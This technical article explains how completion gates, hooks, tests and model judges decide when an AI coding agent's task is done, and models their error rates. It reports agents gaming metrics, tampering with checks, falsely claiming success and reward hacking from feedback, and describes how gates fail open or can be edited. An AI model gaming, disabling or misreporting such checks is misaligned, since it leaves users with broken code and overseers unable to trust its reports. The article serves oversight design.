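# Verification gates and quality thresholds as completion criteria for AI coding agents

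## How a completion gate works

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, edit them and run commands. The program around the model, called the agent harness, supplies the tools, returns their results to the model and determines when a task is over. A completion gate is a check that must pass before the harness ends the task. If the check fails, the agent continues working, even if it has reported that it is finished. The check can be as simple as running the project's own test suite, or it can use a second language model to assess the work against a list of criteria.

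### The agent loop and the claim of "done"

Anthropic documents the loop inside Claude Code, its coding agent. The harness sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model responds with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs the tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool call. In Anthropic's worked example, the request is to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first runs `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its last response is a sentence reporting the fix.

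The loop doesn't require that second test run. If the model had skipped it and written the same closing sentence, the session would have ended in the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's command-line agent Copilot CLI, describes the harness as purely mechanical, with the model deciding when to stop. Copilot CLI emits one signal whenever the loop ends and a second one, `session.task_complete`, only if the model explicitly declares the task fulfilled. Neither signal depends on the state of the code. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without that declaration, the harness inserts a message telling the model to carry on. A model that declares success straight away never receives this message.

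*Bounded Loops* (2026) observes that most agent systems treat a task as done when the agent reports that it is. With a gate, the system relies on a check instead of the agent's report. The work may still be wrong if the check misses errors.

An agent's own judgment is a poor guide to completion because it can claim success when it has failed or keep working when it has already succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a preregistered test in which an agent's own verdict served as the gate. In all 54 cycles, the agent claimed an improvement and the gate accepted it, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. The agent's verdicts matched the results on a task where the finished artifact itself showed whether the work had succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found the opposite mistake. When an agent's own tests first passed, the experimenters asked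 whether it would submit. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases, but in 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, its patch already passed hidden tests.

### One gate, step by step

Claude Code lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, to fixed points in a session. The `Stop` hook runs when the main agent finishes responding. The `TaskCompleted` hook runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as completed, or when a member of a team of agents ends its turn with items still in progress. Anthropic revises these features often; the details here are those of October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a `Stop` gate that runs a test suite goes through these steps:

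1. The model writes a response with no tool call, which would normally end the turn.
2. Claude Code starts the hook's script and passes it a record of the session. The record includes the working directory, the location of the transcript, the agent's last message, any background tasks still running, and a flag named `stop_hook_active`, which is true if a stop hook has already sent the agent back to work.
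3. The script runs the tests and ends with an exit code, the number by which a program reports how it went. Code 0 raises no objection, and the turn ends. Code 2 blocks.
4. After a block, Claude Code gives the model whatever the script wrote to its error stream, as the reason to continue. A script can also exit with 0 and print a structured decision to block, with a reason attached.
5. The model resumes work. When it next tries to stop, the hook runs again.

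The reference's sample script for `TaskCompleted` follows the same pattern. It runs `npm test`, and if the tests fail, it writes a one-line message to the error stream that the agent must fix the failing tests before completing the named task, then exits with 2, which keeps the task open. The test output goes to the ordinary output stream and isn't part of the blocking message, so the agent has to rerun the tests to learn which ones failed. Including the failures in the message would make repairs quicker.

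Two safeguards prevent an endless loop. The first is a cap in Claude Code, which lets stop hooks block the agent eight consecutive times and allows it to stop at the ninth block. Any tool call resets the count, so the cap catches an agent that keeps trying to stop without doing any work. An agent that edits and retests between blocks never reaches the cap, and only a separate limit on turns or spending will end that run. The second safeguard is the `stop_hook_active` flag. Anthropic advises users whose hook reaches the cap to have the script exit early when the flag is true. If a script does only that, it blocks once and then allows the second attempt to stop without running the check. Blocking more times carries a different risk, because each retry gives a faulty check another chance to pass bad work.

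Gates of this kind also fail open. Anthropic warns that exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, does not normally block anything. If a hook is just a test command that returns 1 on failure, the agent can therefore stop even when the tests fail. The agent can also stop if the hook's path is mistyped or its script exceeds the time limit (ten minutes by default). On many other events, users can set Claude Code to treat a broken hook as a block. That setting has no effect on `Stop` and `TaskCompleted`, because a block there sends the agent back to work and the agent cannot repair a hook that will not run. Someone therefore has to test the gate with work that ought to fail.

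`Stop` fires after every finished response, including the answer to a passing question, so running a slow test suite each time can become a nuisance. `TaskCompleted` is more selective, but it misses work that the agent never put on its task list.

### Command, prompt and agent hooks

The hook described so far is a command hook, which runs a script to decide whether the agent can stop. A prompt hook instead sends the session record and a written instruction to a Claude model, which makes one judgment and returns yes or no with a reason. On `Stop`, if the answer is no, Claude Code gives the agent the reason as its next instruction. If the model marks the condition as impossible to satisfy, Claude Code lets the turn end. An agent hook starts a second agent that can read and search the project's files for up to 50 turns before returning its decision. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental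 and recommends command hooks for production work.

In practice, the three differ in how much each can observe. Claude Code's `/goal` command, which sets up a prompt hook for a single session, shows the limit of the middle option. The user types a condition, and after each turn a small model judges from the conversation whether it holds. The model doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic tells users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as all the tests in a given folder passing. The agent runs those tests, and the results appear in the transcript. A condition such as "the login code is secure" would give the model little to judge beyond the agent's account of its work. OpenAI's agent Codex has a command of the same name, also meant for tasks with a verifiable stopping condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes from its 54 cycles that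 a gate has to observe the state that defines success, and that applies here too.

### Kinds of check

Checks differ first in what they inspect. Each kind can pass while the request remains unmet.

| Check | What it inspects | A pass that leaves the request unmet |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Build | Whether the code compiles | The program compiles and computes the wrong total |
| Type check | Whether values fit their declared types | Price and quantity, both whole numbers, are swapped |
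| Tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs | The program crashes on an empty list, which no test tries |
| Coverage | The share of the code that the tests execute | The tests run every line and compare no result |
| Static analysis | Patterns in the source, such as unused variables | Tidy code implements the wrong feature |
| Security scan | Known weaknesses, such as passwords left in the code | Any customer can open another customer's invoice |
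| Model's grade | The change, read against written criteria | The model overlooks a loop that stops one item early |

Compilers, linters (programs that flag suspect patterns in source code) and stable tests are deterministic checks because they give the same result on the same code every time. A model judge may give different results. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls these two kinds of control "computational" and "inferential". It also distinguishes guides, which steer the agent before it acts, from sensors, which give it feedback afterwards. A completion gate is a sensor that can also block completion.

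Who runs the check also matters. The weakest arrangement is a prompt instruction asking the agent to test its own work, because the agent may not follow it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares such instructions with gates that reopen the work when the agent tries to finish, and with an independent critic, a model that starts without the agent's conversation history and returns findings for repair. The critic receives the task and the changes, and in one version it also receives the record of how the agent worked. That record is useful, but it may also expose the critic to the agent's reasoning. GitLab recommends a reviewer with no access to that reasoning, arguing that a reviewer who shares the author's assumptions tends to miss the same edge cases.

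Finally, a check may block the agent or only advise it. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs a quick check after every edit to a Python file and appends the findings to the tool's result. The agent sees an undefined name immediately but can ignore it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one feature over several stages, uses "gate" to mean a hidden test run at the end of a stage. This run records failure without blocking or informing the agent, so it is a measurement rather than a completion gate. Many real gates both block and advise. Some use a severity rule, so that a leaked password blocks completion but a long function only produces a warning. Others block when a model's score falls below a threshold.

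### Inside the session, at the pull request, at merge

During the agent's session, checks run either after each edit or when the agent tries to stop. Once the change is submitted as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared code, a separate server usually runs the checks again and reviewers read the change. The hosting service can then refuse to merge it until the required checks have passed and a person has approved it.

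GitLab argues for running every fixed-rule check as close to the writing of the code as possible, because a violation that takes seconds to fix in the editor requires another round of review if it is caught later. That is surely right for feedback, but early gates are weaker for enforcement because the agent may be able to edit them. A project's hooks live in a settings file beside the code, Claude Code normally picks up edits to that file during the session, and the tests are ordinary files in the same project. Hooks that an administrator sets centrally are harder to switch off. A later gate can start from a clean copy of the project, with a test command that someone fixed before the agent met its first failure, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. It can also include human review when the stakes are high enough. GitLab's example is that a change to access-control code deserves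 deeper review than a change to documentation.

### Gate errors, gaming and honest failure

Suppose the request is to repair a function that sorts invoices by date, and the gate is a test suite with a coverage requirement.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| False accept | The gate passes work that does not meet the request | All test invoices fall in one year, so a function that ignores the year passes |
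| False reject | The gate blocks work that does meet the request | The sort is right, but an unrelated test times out on a slow network |
| Specification gaming | The work meets the literal criterion and misses what the requester wanted | The function returns stored answers for the three lists in the tests and sorts nothing else |
| Metric gaming | Specification gaming of a number | To reach 80% coverage, the agent adds tests that call functions and compare no result |
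| Check tampering | The agent changes, disables or bypasses the check instead of doing the work | The agent marks the failing sort test as skipped |
| Honest incomplete work | The agent stops short and reports it | The agent reports that invoices without a date still sort wrongly |
| False claim of success | The agent reports a success that did not happen | The agent reports that all tests pass when two fail |

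A gate can produce false accepts and false rejects even when the agent does nothing wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a false accept in which a test runner finds no tests and returns zero, the code for success. *Done, But Still Working* reports false rejects by a model judge, which asked for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

A false accept can result from successful gaming or from an ordinary bug that the tests miss. The function that ignores the year may be an honest mistake. Stored answers for exactly the three lists in the tests are hard to explain as an attempt at sorting, and the word "gaming" is best kept for work like this, which makes sense only as a way to pass the check. Tampering can be harder to recognise than it appears in the table. Sometimes a test is wrong and correcting it is part of the job, so whether an edit to an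 expected value counts as tampering depends on the task.

A false claim is a fault in what the agent reports, and it may accompany any kind of work. An agent that stores the answers and openly says so is gaming without making a false claim. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) records whether the agent ended the run by declaring completion or by escalating to a human, and separately uses held-out tests to judge whether the patch is correct. It counts a claim of verification as supported only if the agent successfully ran something relevant to the task on the version of the code it delivered. A correct patch can therefore come with an unsupported claim, as when the agent says the tests pass without having run them and they happen to pass.

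Simple gates are worst at handling work that an agent honestly reports as incomplete. A script that can only pass or block sends the agent back to work whether it reports a remaining fault or hides it. A prompt hook's "impossible" verdict gives the honest agent a way to stop, as does a tool for escalating to a human. GitHub instead uses Copilot's autopilot message to tell the model to settle open questions by itself and keep working.

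## What a pass proves, in theory

A pass is evidence that the work is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on r, the share of an agent's attempts that meet the request; a, the chance that correct work passes the gate; and b, the chance that incorrect work passes. False rejects bring a below 1, and false accepts bring b above 0.

### The acceptance formula

Take 1,000 attempts with r = 0.61, a = 0.95 and b = 0.20. Of the 610 right attempts, about 580 pass. Of the 390 wrong ones, 78 pass. That makes 658 accepted pieces of work, of which 88% are right. The same steps in letters give the share of accepted work that is right:

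> ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

This is Bayes' rule, and the gate's effect is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is right are r to 1 − r, here about 1.6 to 1. A pass multiplies them by a/b, here 4.75, which gives 7.4 to 1. If wrong work passes as easily as right work, the multiplier is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the work is right. The same gate also gives much less assurance when the agent is rarely right. At r = 0.05, only 20% of the accepted work is right.

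In practice, the multiplier can be small. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured a and b for language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A judge picked at random from a pool of eight accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.8.

A gate that blocks work without allowing another attempt can raise the proportion of delivered work that is correct, but it can't increase the amount of correct work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real projects, the agent that Iyengar examined resolved 32.5% of issues with one patch per issue. Filtering those patches through a model judge cut the figure to 25.1%, because the judge also rejected correct patches.

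### Retrying until the gate passes

Keep a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, and suppose that 70% of tasks are easy for the agent (r = 0.85) and 30% are hard (r = 0.05). The average r is still 0.61, so one attempt gives the result above: the gate accepts about 66% of tasks, and 88% of the accepted work is right. Now let the agent make up to ten independent attempts at each task, stopping at the first pass. The gate accepts about 98% of tasks, but only 75% of the accepted work is right. For 1,000 tasks, rounded to whole numbers:

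| Attempt | Newly accepted | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 658 | 580 | 78 | 88% |
| 2 | 150 | 103 | 47 | 69% |
| 3 | 57 | 23 | 34 | 41% |
| 4 | 34 | 9 | 25 | 26% |
| 5 to 10 | 82 | 17 | 65 | 20% |
| All ten | 980 | 731 | 249 | 75% |

Accepted work gets worse because the easy tasks leave the queue early. After one rejection, two-thirds of the remaining tasks are hard, and after two rejections 90% are. An attempt at a hard task has a 4.75% chance of being right and passing and a 19% chance of being wrong and passing, so each retry is four times as likely to produce a false accept as a correct one. Retries therefore turn visible failures into false accepts. By the tenth attempt, 280 of the 300 hard tasks have passed, 224 of them with wrong work.

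If every task had r = 0.61, retrying would do no such damage. Iyengar proves that, for equally difficult tasks, the chance of delivering correct work is the chance that at least one attempt passes multiplied by the share of passing work that is correct, as given by the acceptance formula. More attempts raise the first factor and leave the second at 88%.

The retries in the example also deliver 151 more correct results. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much worse a false accept is than an unfinished task. If a false accept does as much harm as a correct result does good, the second attempt is worth making but the third isn't.

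Lowering b matters more here than raising a, because the agent can still produce another right solution after the gate wrongly rejects one. Halving b to 0.10 lifts the share right after ten attempts from 75% to 82%, while raising a to 1 leaves it at 75%. *T1* (2025) has a related theorem for a toy case in which half of all answers are right and the system submits the highest-scoring of several. In that case, a checker that rejects more of the wrong answers always raises the chance that the submitted one is right.

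### What independence assumes

The example assumes that each attempt at a given task has the same chance of being right, regardless of earlier attempts, and that each wrong attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of passing the gate.

When the gate is a test suite, each wrong attempt probably doesn't get a fresh chance of passing, because the suite has the same gaps every time. Suppose instead that one task in five, regardless of difficulty, has tests so thin that any wrong attempt passes, and that no wrong attempt passes on the other four. The average b is still 0.20, and one attempt still gives 66% accepted and 88% right. Ten attempts, however, now accept about 85% of tasks, and 91% of the accepted work is right. The thin suites accept most of their wrong work on the first attempt, and nearly all later passes come from suites that only right work can pass. The fall to 75% therefore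 depends on different wrong attempts finding different gaps, which probably happens to some extent in most real suites.

Misjudging how much problems vary in difficulty also makes forecasts inaccurate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per try. If the problems were all equally difficult, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Iyengar's estimate from each problem's measured success rate is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

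A second opinion from a model judge is also not fresh evidence when judges share blind spots, and more checking helps only if it increases a/b. In the MATH-500 data, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by only 2.6%, which makes a pass slightly weaker evidence. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of right answers by 7%.

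### Resampling code against imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested the retry argument on code. It used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, as the gate. It then checked the passing solutions for correctness with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

Their main argument is that retries can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing solutions that are right. If that share is 80% for a weak model, a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead however many times the weak model retries. On both collections, several weaker models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Passing solutions from weaker models were also more often wrong. The false accepts that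 the researchers read by hand included a function that turned decimals into whole numbers and one that failed on an empty list.

The share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts because tasks were mostly either easy or hard, and the hard ones stayed in the queue. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues fit a two-group model to Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted model, 58% of tasks are easy, with r = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with r = 0.13, while a = 1 and b = 0.25. With these values, the acceptance formula gives 84% right among accepted work after one attempt and 72% after ten. When the penalty for a false accept was four times the value of a right solution, the best limit in their experiments was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computing was free.

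The exercises were small, the models were older, and they retried without seeing why they had failed. The effect also came largely from a subset of exercises with poor tests, which fits thin test suites better than a uniform b. Still, the ceiling holds for any gate with false accepts if retrying changes neither r nor b.

Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong solutions passed the original tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of passing work that is wrong, while Iyengar means the share of wrong work that passes, which is b. A stronger model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, but its passes can still be more trustworthy because it makes fewer mistakes. With r = 0.90,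 a = 1 and b = 0.31, 97% of passes are right. Because b changes with the model, a value measured on last year's model does not carry over to this year's.

### Goodhart's law at the gate

So far b has been a fixed property of the agent and the gate. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. Its basic model is a gate in which someone has a goal, can observe only a metric, and permits whatever scores at or above a threshold.

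Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, so it affects any inexact metric. Suppose an agent writes twenty patches and the harness keeps the one that a model judge scored highest. That patch is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. If quality and noise vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a patch that scores two points above average is on average only one point better in quality. Choosing by score still helps, but the score overstates the gain.

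In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, short functions are usually easier to read than long ones in code that hasn't been optimised for length, but a gate that repeatedly requires shorter functions can produce hundreds of three-line fragments that nobody can follow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation grows stronger.

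Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a metric directly instead of improving what normally produces it. Careful developers write many assertions (lines that compare a result with its expected value) and make fewer mistakes, so a high assertion count may well correlate with good code in existing projects. Requiring ten assertions in every test file raises the count without making whoever writes the code more careful.

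Adversarial Goodhart involves another actor with a goal of its own. The subtype that best fits a coding agent is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The person in charge rewards a metric, and the agent moves it in a way the person had not considered. The invoice function that stores the answers to its three tests is an example, if the agent wrote it to pass them.

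In the acceptance formula, regressional error is already part of b. It makes a pass weaker evidence, but by a stable amount that needs to be measured only once. The other three mechanisms change the relation between passing and being correct after that measurement is made. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) goes further and argues, mainly about gates used as training rewards, that no fixed check stays reliable as the model behind the agent improves.

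How much harm this does depends on the size of the worst errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between goal and metric. Pushing the metric further can be useless, which is the weak form of the law, or harmful, which is the strong form and is more likely when the tail is long. For code, a missed rounding error is a small difference, and a function that passes every test but works on no other input is a very large one. If a gate lets through even a few solutions of the second kind, an agent under pressure to pass can find one.

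### When the agent reads the failure message

Attempts are no longer independent once the agent uses the gate's reason for rejecting its work to revise it. A message that the test expected 42 and received 41 may lead the agent to find the faulty loop, which raises r, or to hard-code 42 for that input, which raises b. The rows below show how much this difference matters in the retry example. Each row changes the values from the second attempt onward and allows ten attempts in all.

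| After the first rejection | Tasks accepted | Accepted work that is right |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Nothing changes | 98% | 75% |
| b rises from 0.20 to 0.40 | over 99% | 71% |
| r on hard tasks rises from 0.05 to 0.30 | over 99% | 84% |
| Both | over 99% | 80% |

An observer who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell the last three rows apart.

Researchers use the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where an agent's score improves through feedback within one session, with no training, while the quality the score stands for stalls or falls. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with GPT-3.5. For five rounds, one copy of the model edited a college application essay and another scored it against written criteria. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while human readers' scores fell in the last round. A third copy,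 which saw each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. These results give some support for giving a critic a fresh context, though essays are far more subjective than code. Both the judge's and the human readers' scores rose for grammar and punctuation, the most checkable criterion. The effect was milder with GPT-4.

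*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) compared independent attempts with attempts that followed feedback. In one task, the only way to get a high score was to edit a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. When it saw its low score and had to reflect on how to improve, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. Honest work could not succeed, so the design holds r at zero and only b can vary. The experiment shows that feedback can lead a model to a way of passing that independent retries almost never find, but it can't show how often an agent would use it when honest work could also pass.

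In a later test, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents could pass honestly. They built whole programs against visible tests of single features, and were then scored on held-out tests that combined those features. Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but more rounds of refinement did not close the gap to the held-out scores, and the worst gaps often widened. *SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it is surely honest failure to make the features work together, so it is safer to treat the gap as a measure of false accepts. More search also sometimes produced better programs. With OpenAI's Codex, the strategy that branched among several candidates had the best held-out score.

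### When feedback is worth the risk

The case for gates depends on r. Resampling theory treats a rejection only as a signal to sample again, but a useful failure message also helps the agent see what went wrong. Among the papers that warn about feedback, Pan and colleagues still cite work in which repeated self-refinement significantly improved code, and McKee-Reid and colleagues list coding among the tasks where it helps. If feedback makes correct solutions more likely, it raises the ceiling in the resampling argument.

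The odds form of the formula gives the condition. Write r′ and b′ for the values after feedback, and leave a unchanged. Accepted work becomes more trustworthy if

> r′/(1 − r′) divided by r/(1 − r) is greater than b′/b

Feedback has to multiply the odds that the work is right by more than it multiplies the chance that wrong work passes. If b doubles, the odds have to more than double, which means r has to rise from 5% to just under 10% on the hard tasks and from 85% to about 92% on the easy ones. A failure message that reveals part of the answer is therefore easier to justify on hard tasks, as long as the agent also learns something from it. If a changes as well, the right-hand side becomes b′/b divided by a′/a.

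This condition compares single attempts on one kind of task. Even if a gate meets the condition at every step of a run, the share of accepted work that is correct can be lower at the end than after the first attempt, because hard tasks make up more and more of the queue. In the last row of the table, feedback does more good than harm, but that share still falls from 88% after one attempt to 80% at the end.

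### Rates that someone has to measure

None of this gives the values of r, a or b for a particular project, and a log of passes and failures won't reveal them. Suppose the log shows that a gate accepted 66% of first attempts, and a is 0.95. The same log is consistent with b = 0, where r is about 0.69 and all the accepted work is right, and with b = 0.50, where r is about 0.35 and only about half the accepted work is right.

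To separate them, someone has to judge a sample of both accepted and rejected work by other means. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection among outputs and prompt revision, and likewise concludes that reliable improvement needs evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. Iyengar estimates the rates from a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task with correct labels, and uses them to choose how many attempts and checks to run. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight. The planner only has to rank the options, which is easier than forecasting how much accepted work will be correct.

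A pilot of independent attempts doesn't measure what happens after feedback, so r′ and b′ must be estimated from a separate sample of work that passed on a second or later attempt. The labels are also imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues count a solution as correct if it passes the extended tests, and they note that any errors those tests miss would make the true gap larger.

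## Choosing thresholds and severity rules

How sure a gate should be before it passes work depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Write C_FA for the cost of a false accept, C_FR for the cost of a false reject and p for the probability that the work is right. On average, accepting the work costs (1 − p) × C_FA and rejecting it costs p × C_FR. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

> p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

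If a false accept and a false reject are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accept is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9. In the earlier example, 88% of the work the gate accepted after one attempt was correct, which is just below 0.9. With the same agent, b would have to drop from 0.20 to about 0.165 to reach that threshold.

A false reject does little harm when the agent can try again, but a lot when the rejected work is discarded. A false accept does more harm in payment code than on an internal page, so a single project may need several thresholds.

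Human review is a third option. If a review costs C_H and the reviewer always judges correctly, the gate should accept without review only when p is at least 1 − C_H/C_FA, and reject without review only when p is at most C_H/C_FR. With C_FA = 9, C_FR = 1 and C_H = 0.5, it should accept when p is at least about 0.94, reject when p is at most 0.5, and send the work to a reviewer when p is in between.

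The same arithmetic applies to published error counts. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked GPT-4o whether short programs met their descriptions. On MBPP, a prompt that also required an explanation cut false accepts from 19 to 0 but raised false rejects from 184 to 451. Each avoided false accept therefore came with 14 extra false rejects, so the stricter prompt is worth using only if a false accept does at least 14 times as much harm as a false reject. On HumanEval, the break-even ratio was 19. This ratio would be lower for an agent that produces more wrong code.

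*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a team that deliberately chose a strict model judge. On the team's benchmark, the judge rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones. The team preferred to show engineers fewer patches because bad ones waste their review time and reduce their trust in the system.

### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but a model judge usually gives a score, such as 8 out of 10. That score doesn't mean the work has an 80% chance of being right. To calibrate the scores, someone has to independently check a sample of scored work and calculate the share that is right at each score.

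A threshold should depend on how much of the work scoring exactly at that threshold is right, which a good average across higher scores can hide. Suppose the bar is 90%, and the sample contains 160 pieces of work that scored 8 or more, of which 148 (92.5%) are right. Of the 40 that scored exactly 8, however, only 33 (82.5%) are right. If a false accept counts as a loss of 9 and a false reject as a loss of 1, accepting these 40 gives a total loss of 63 and rejecting them gives 33, so the threshold should be 9.

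Confidence figures need the same treatment, even though they look like probabilities. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.9 to the confidence of a small Llama model. The model's "correct" verdicts were then right more than 80% of the time, and its "incorrect" verdicts about 90% of the time. Raising the threshold made both kinds of verdict more reliable but left more programs without a verdict.

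A threshold can also be far too strict. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a system that comments on violations of coding guidelines. Its developers began with a confidence threshold of 0.98 to protect users' trust. When they sampled several hundred results, around 80% of the predictions below the threshold were correct. Confidence scores for Python were also distributed differently from those for other languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't solve the problem, because each language had hundreds of guidelines and the model's accuracy varied among them.

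Calibration can also go out of date as agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested fixed model judges on SWE-bench patches from many agents. The judges accepted more of the successful patches from better agents, but their acceptance of failed patches rose faster, so the gap between the two rates narrowed (correlations between −0.72 and −0.78). This is an association among public configurations of one agent framework, so it doesn't prove that a better agent causes worse judging, but it fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models' mistakes get past tests more often.

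The judges' false acceptance in that study was also 38 to 48 points higher on hard issues, which no other agent solved, than on easy ones, which every other agent solved. The retry example used the same b for easy and hard tasks, so it may understate how much wrong work builds up when an agent keeps trying. A team should recalibrate after any change of agent, judge or prompt. *RCL* (2026), a paper on confidence labels for generated code, likewise advises setting the threshold on each organisation's own data and watching for drift.

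### Testing a gate with known work

The direct way to measure a gate is to run it on work whose quality is already known. The share of good work that passes is an estimate of a, and the share of broken work that passes is an estimate of b.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero2Repo* for a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects that hidden tests then check. A reference version, adapted from the original open-source project, had to pass every test. The researchers then made faulty variants of a passing implementation by breaking some specified behaviour, emptying out the implementation, or adding a forbidden shortcut, and the tests had to reject them all. One suite accepted a program that violated a stated ban on input and output, and another did not test a rule about status codes. Ten of the first 11 tasks needed more than one round of validation, though the rounds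 also covered specifications and environments. Each task's package includes the broken versions and their expected results, so anyone who changes the tests can rerun the audit.

If a gate rejects all 30 broken changes in a small audit, b, the share of broken changes it passes, could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Deliberate defects may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, so it helps to add faults that surfaced after past changes passed the gate.

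The audit should also include good work, because a gate that flags everything catches every fault. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and recorded whether a model's critique mentioned them. They also recorded nitpicks and bugs the model had made up, since a model can catch more bugs by writing a longer critique.

Sometimes the correct label is uncertain. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared an LLM judge with human consensus on 115 patches, 34 of which the human raters had initially disagreed about. The judge wrongly accepted 14 of those 34, but only 8 of the other 81. Labels from tests can also be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that in a few apparent false rejects, the judge had correctly rejected bad code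 that passed the tests.

An audit should report both error rates, because precision, the share of flagged items that really have a problem, can mislead. In *SWE-Bench++* (2025), three models that looked for problematic benchmark tasks all had a precision between 0.93 and 0.95. The published rates imply that about 89% of the tasks were problematic, so flagging everything would have given a precision of 0.89. The models' error rates differed widely. GPT-5 flagged 37% of the problematic tasks and 15% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 92% and 62%.

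Measuring how often a check is wrong makes it possible to correct the rates it produces. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) used a classifier to estimate how often coding agents stopped without verifying their last edit. A blind audit found that the classifier's "unverified" labels were right 83.3% of the time and its "verified" labels 96.7%. Correcting for these errors lowered the raw rate of 25.1% to the published estimate of 23.4%. Other versions of the classifier gave raw rates of up to 42.1%, so the choice of classifier affected the result much more than the correction did.

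### Noisy grades and long lists of checks

Suppose a model judge's scores vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.5. Code with a true quality of 7.5 then reaches a threshold of 8 about 16% of the time. If the harness grades the same unchanged code up to five times and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 58%.

Averaging the five grades instead cuts the chance to about 1.3%. It also makes good work less likely to fail. A piece of true quality 8.5 would fail a single grading 16% of the time, but the average of five only 1.3% of the time. Averaging reduces only independent noise, so if the judge consistently overrates work with a certain fault, all five grades will be too high.

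The simplest protection is to keep a gate's first verdict until the code changes. Bernstein's *Quality Pipeline*, which documents a program that runs coding agents and checks their output, describes this as a default setting in which the program reuses a gate's result when the change is identical.

Long lists of required checks can block too much good work. If ten checks each wrongly fail 2% of good work, and they fail independently, together they block about 18% of it. To keep the total at 5%, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5%. If all ten always fail together, for example when the network is down, the total stays at 2%.

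Another required check may still be worth adding if it lowers b by a larger proportion than it lowers a. For example, a check helps a little if it passes 98% of good work and 90% of the bad work that earlier checks missed.

### Averages, vetoes and ceilings

A gate with several scores needs a rule for combining them. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods at once to grade agents that other agents built. The rubric for one task, building a translator for scientific PDFs, gives 35 points for meaning and terminology, 35 for formulas and data, 12 for page structure, 8 each for an alignment file and a viewer, and 2 for delivery.

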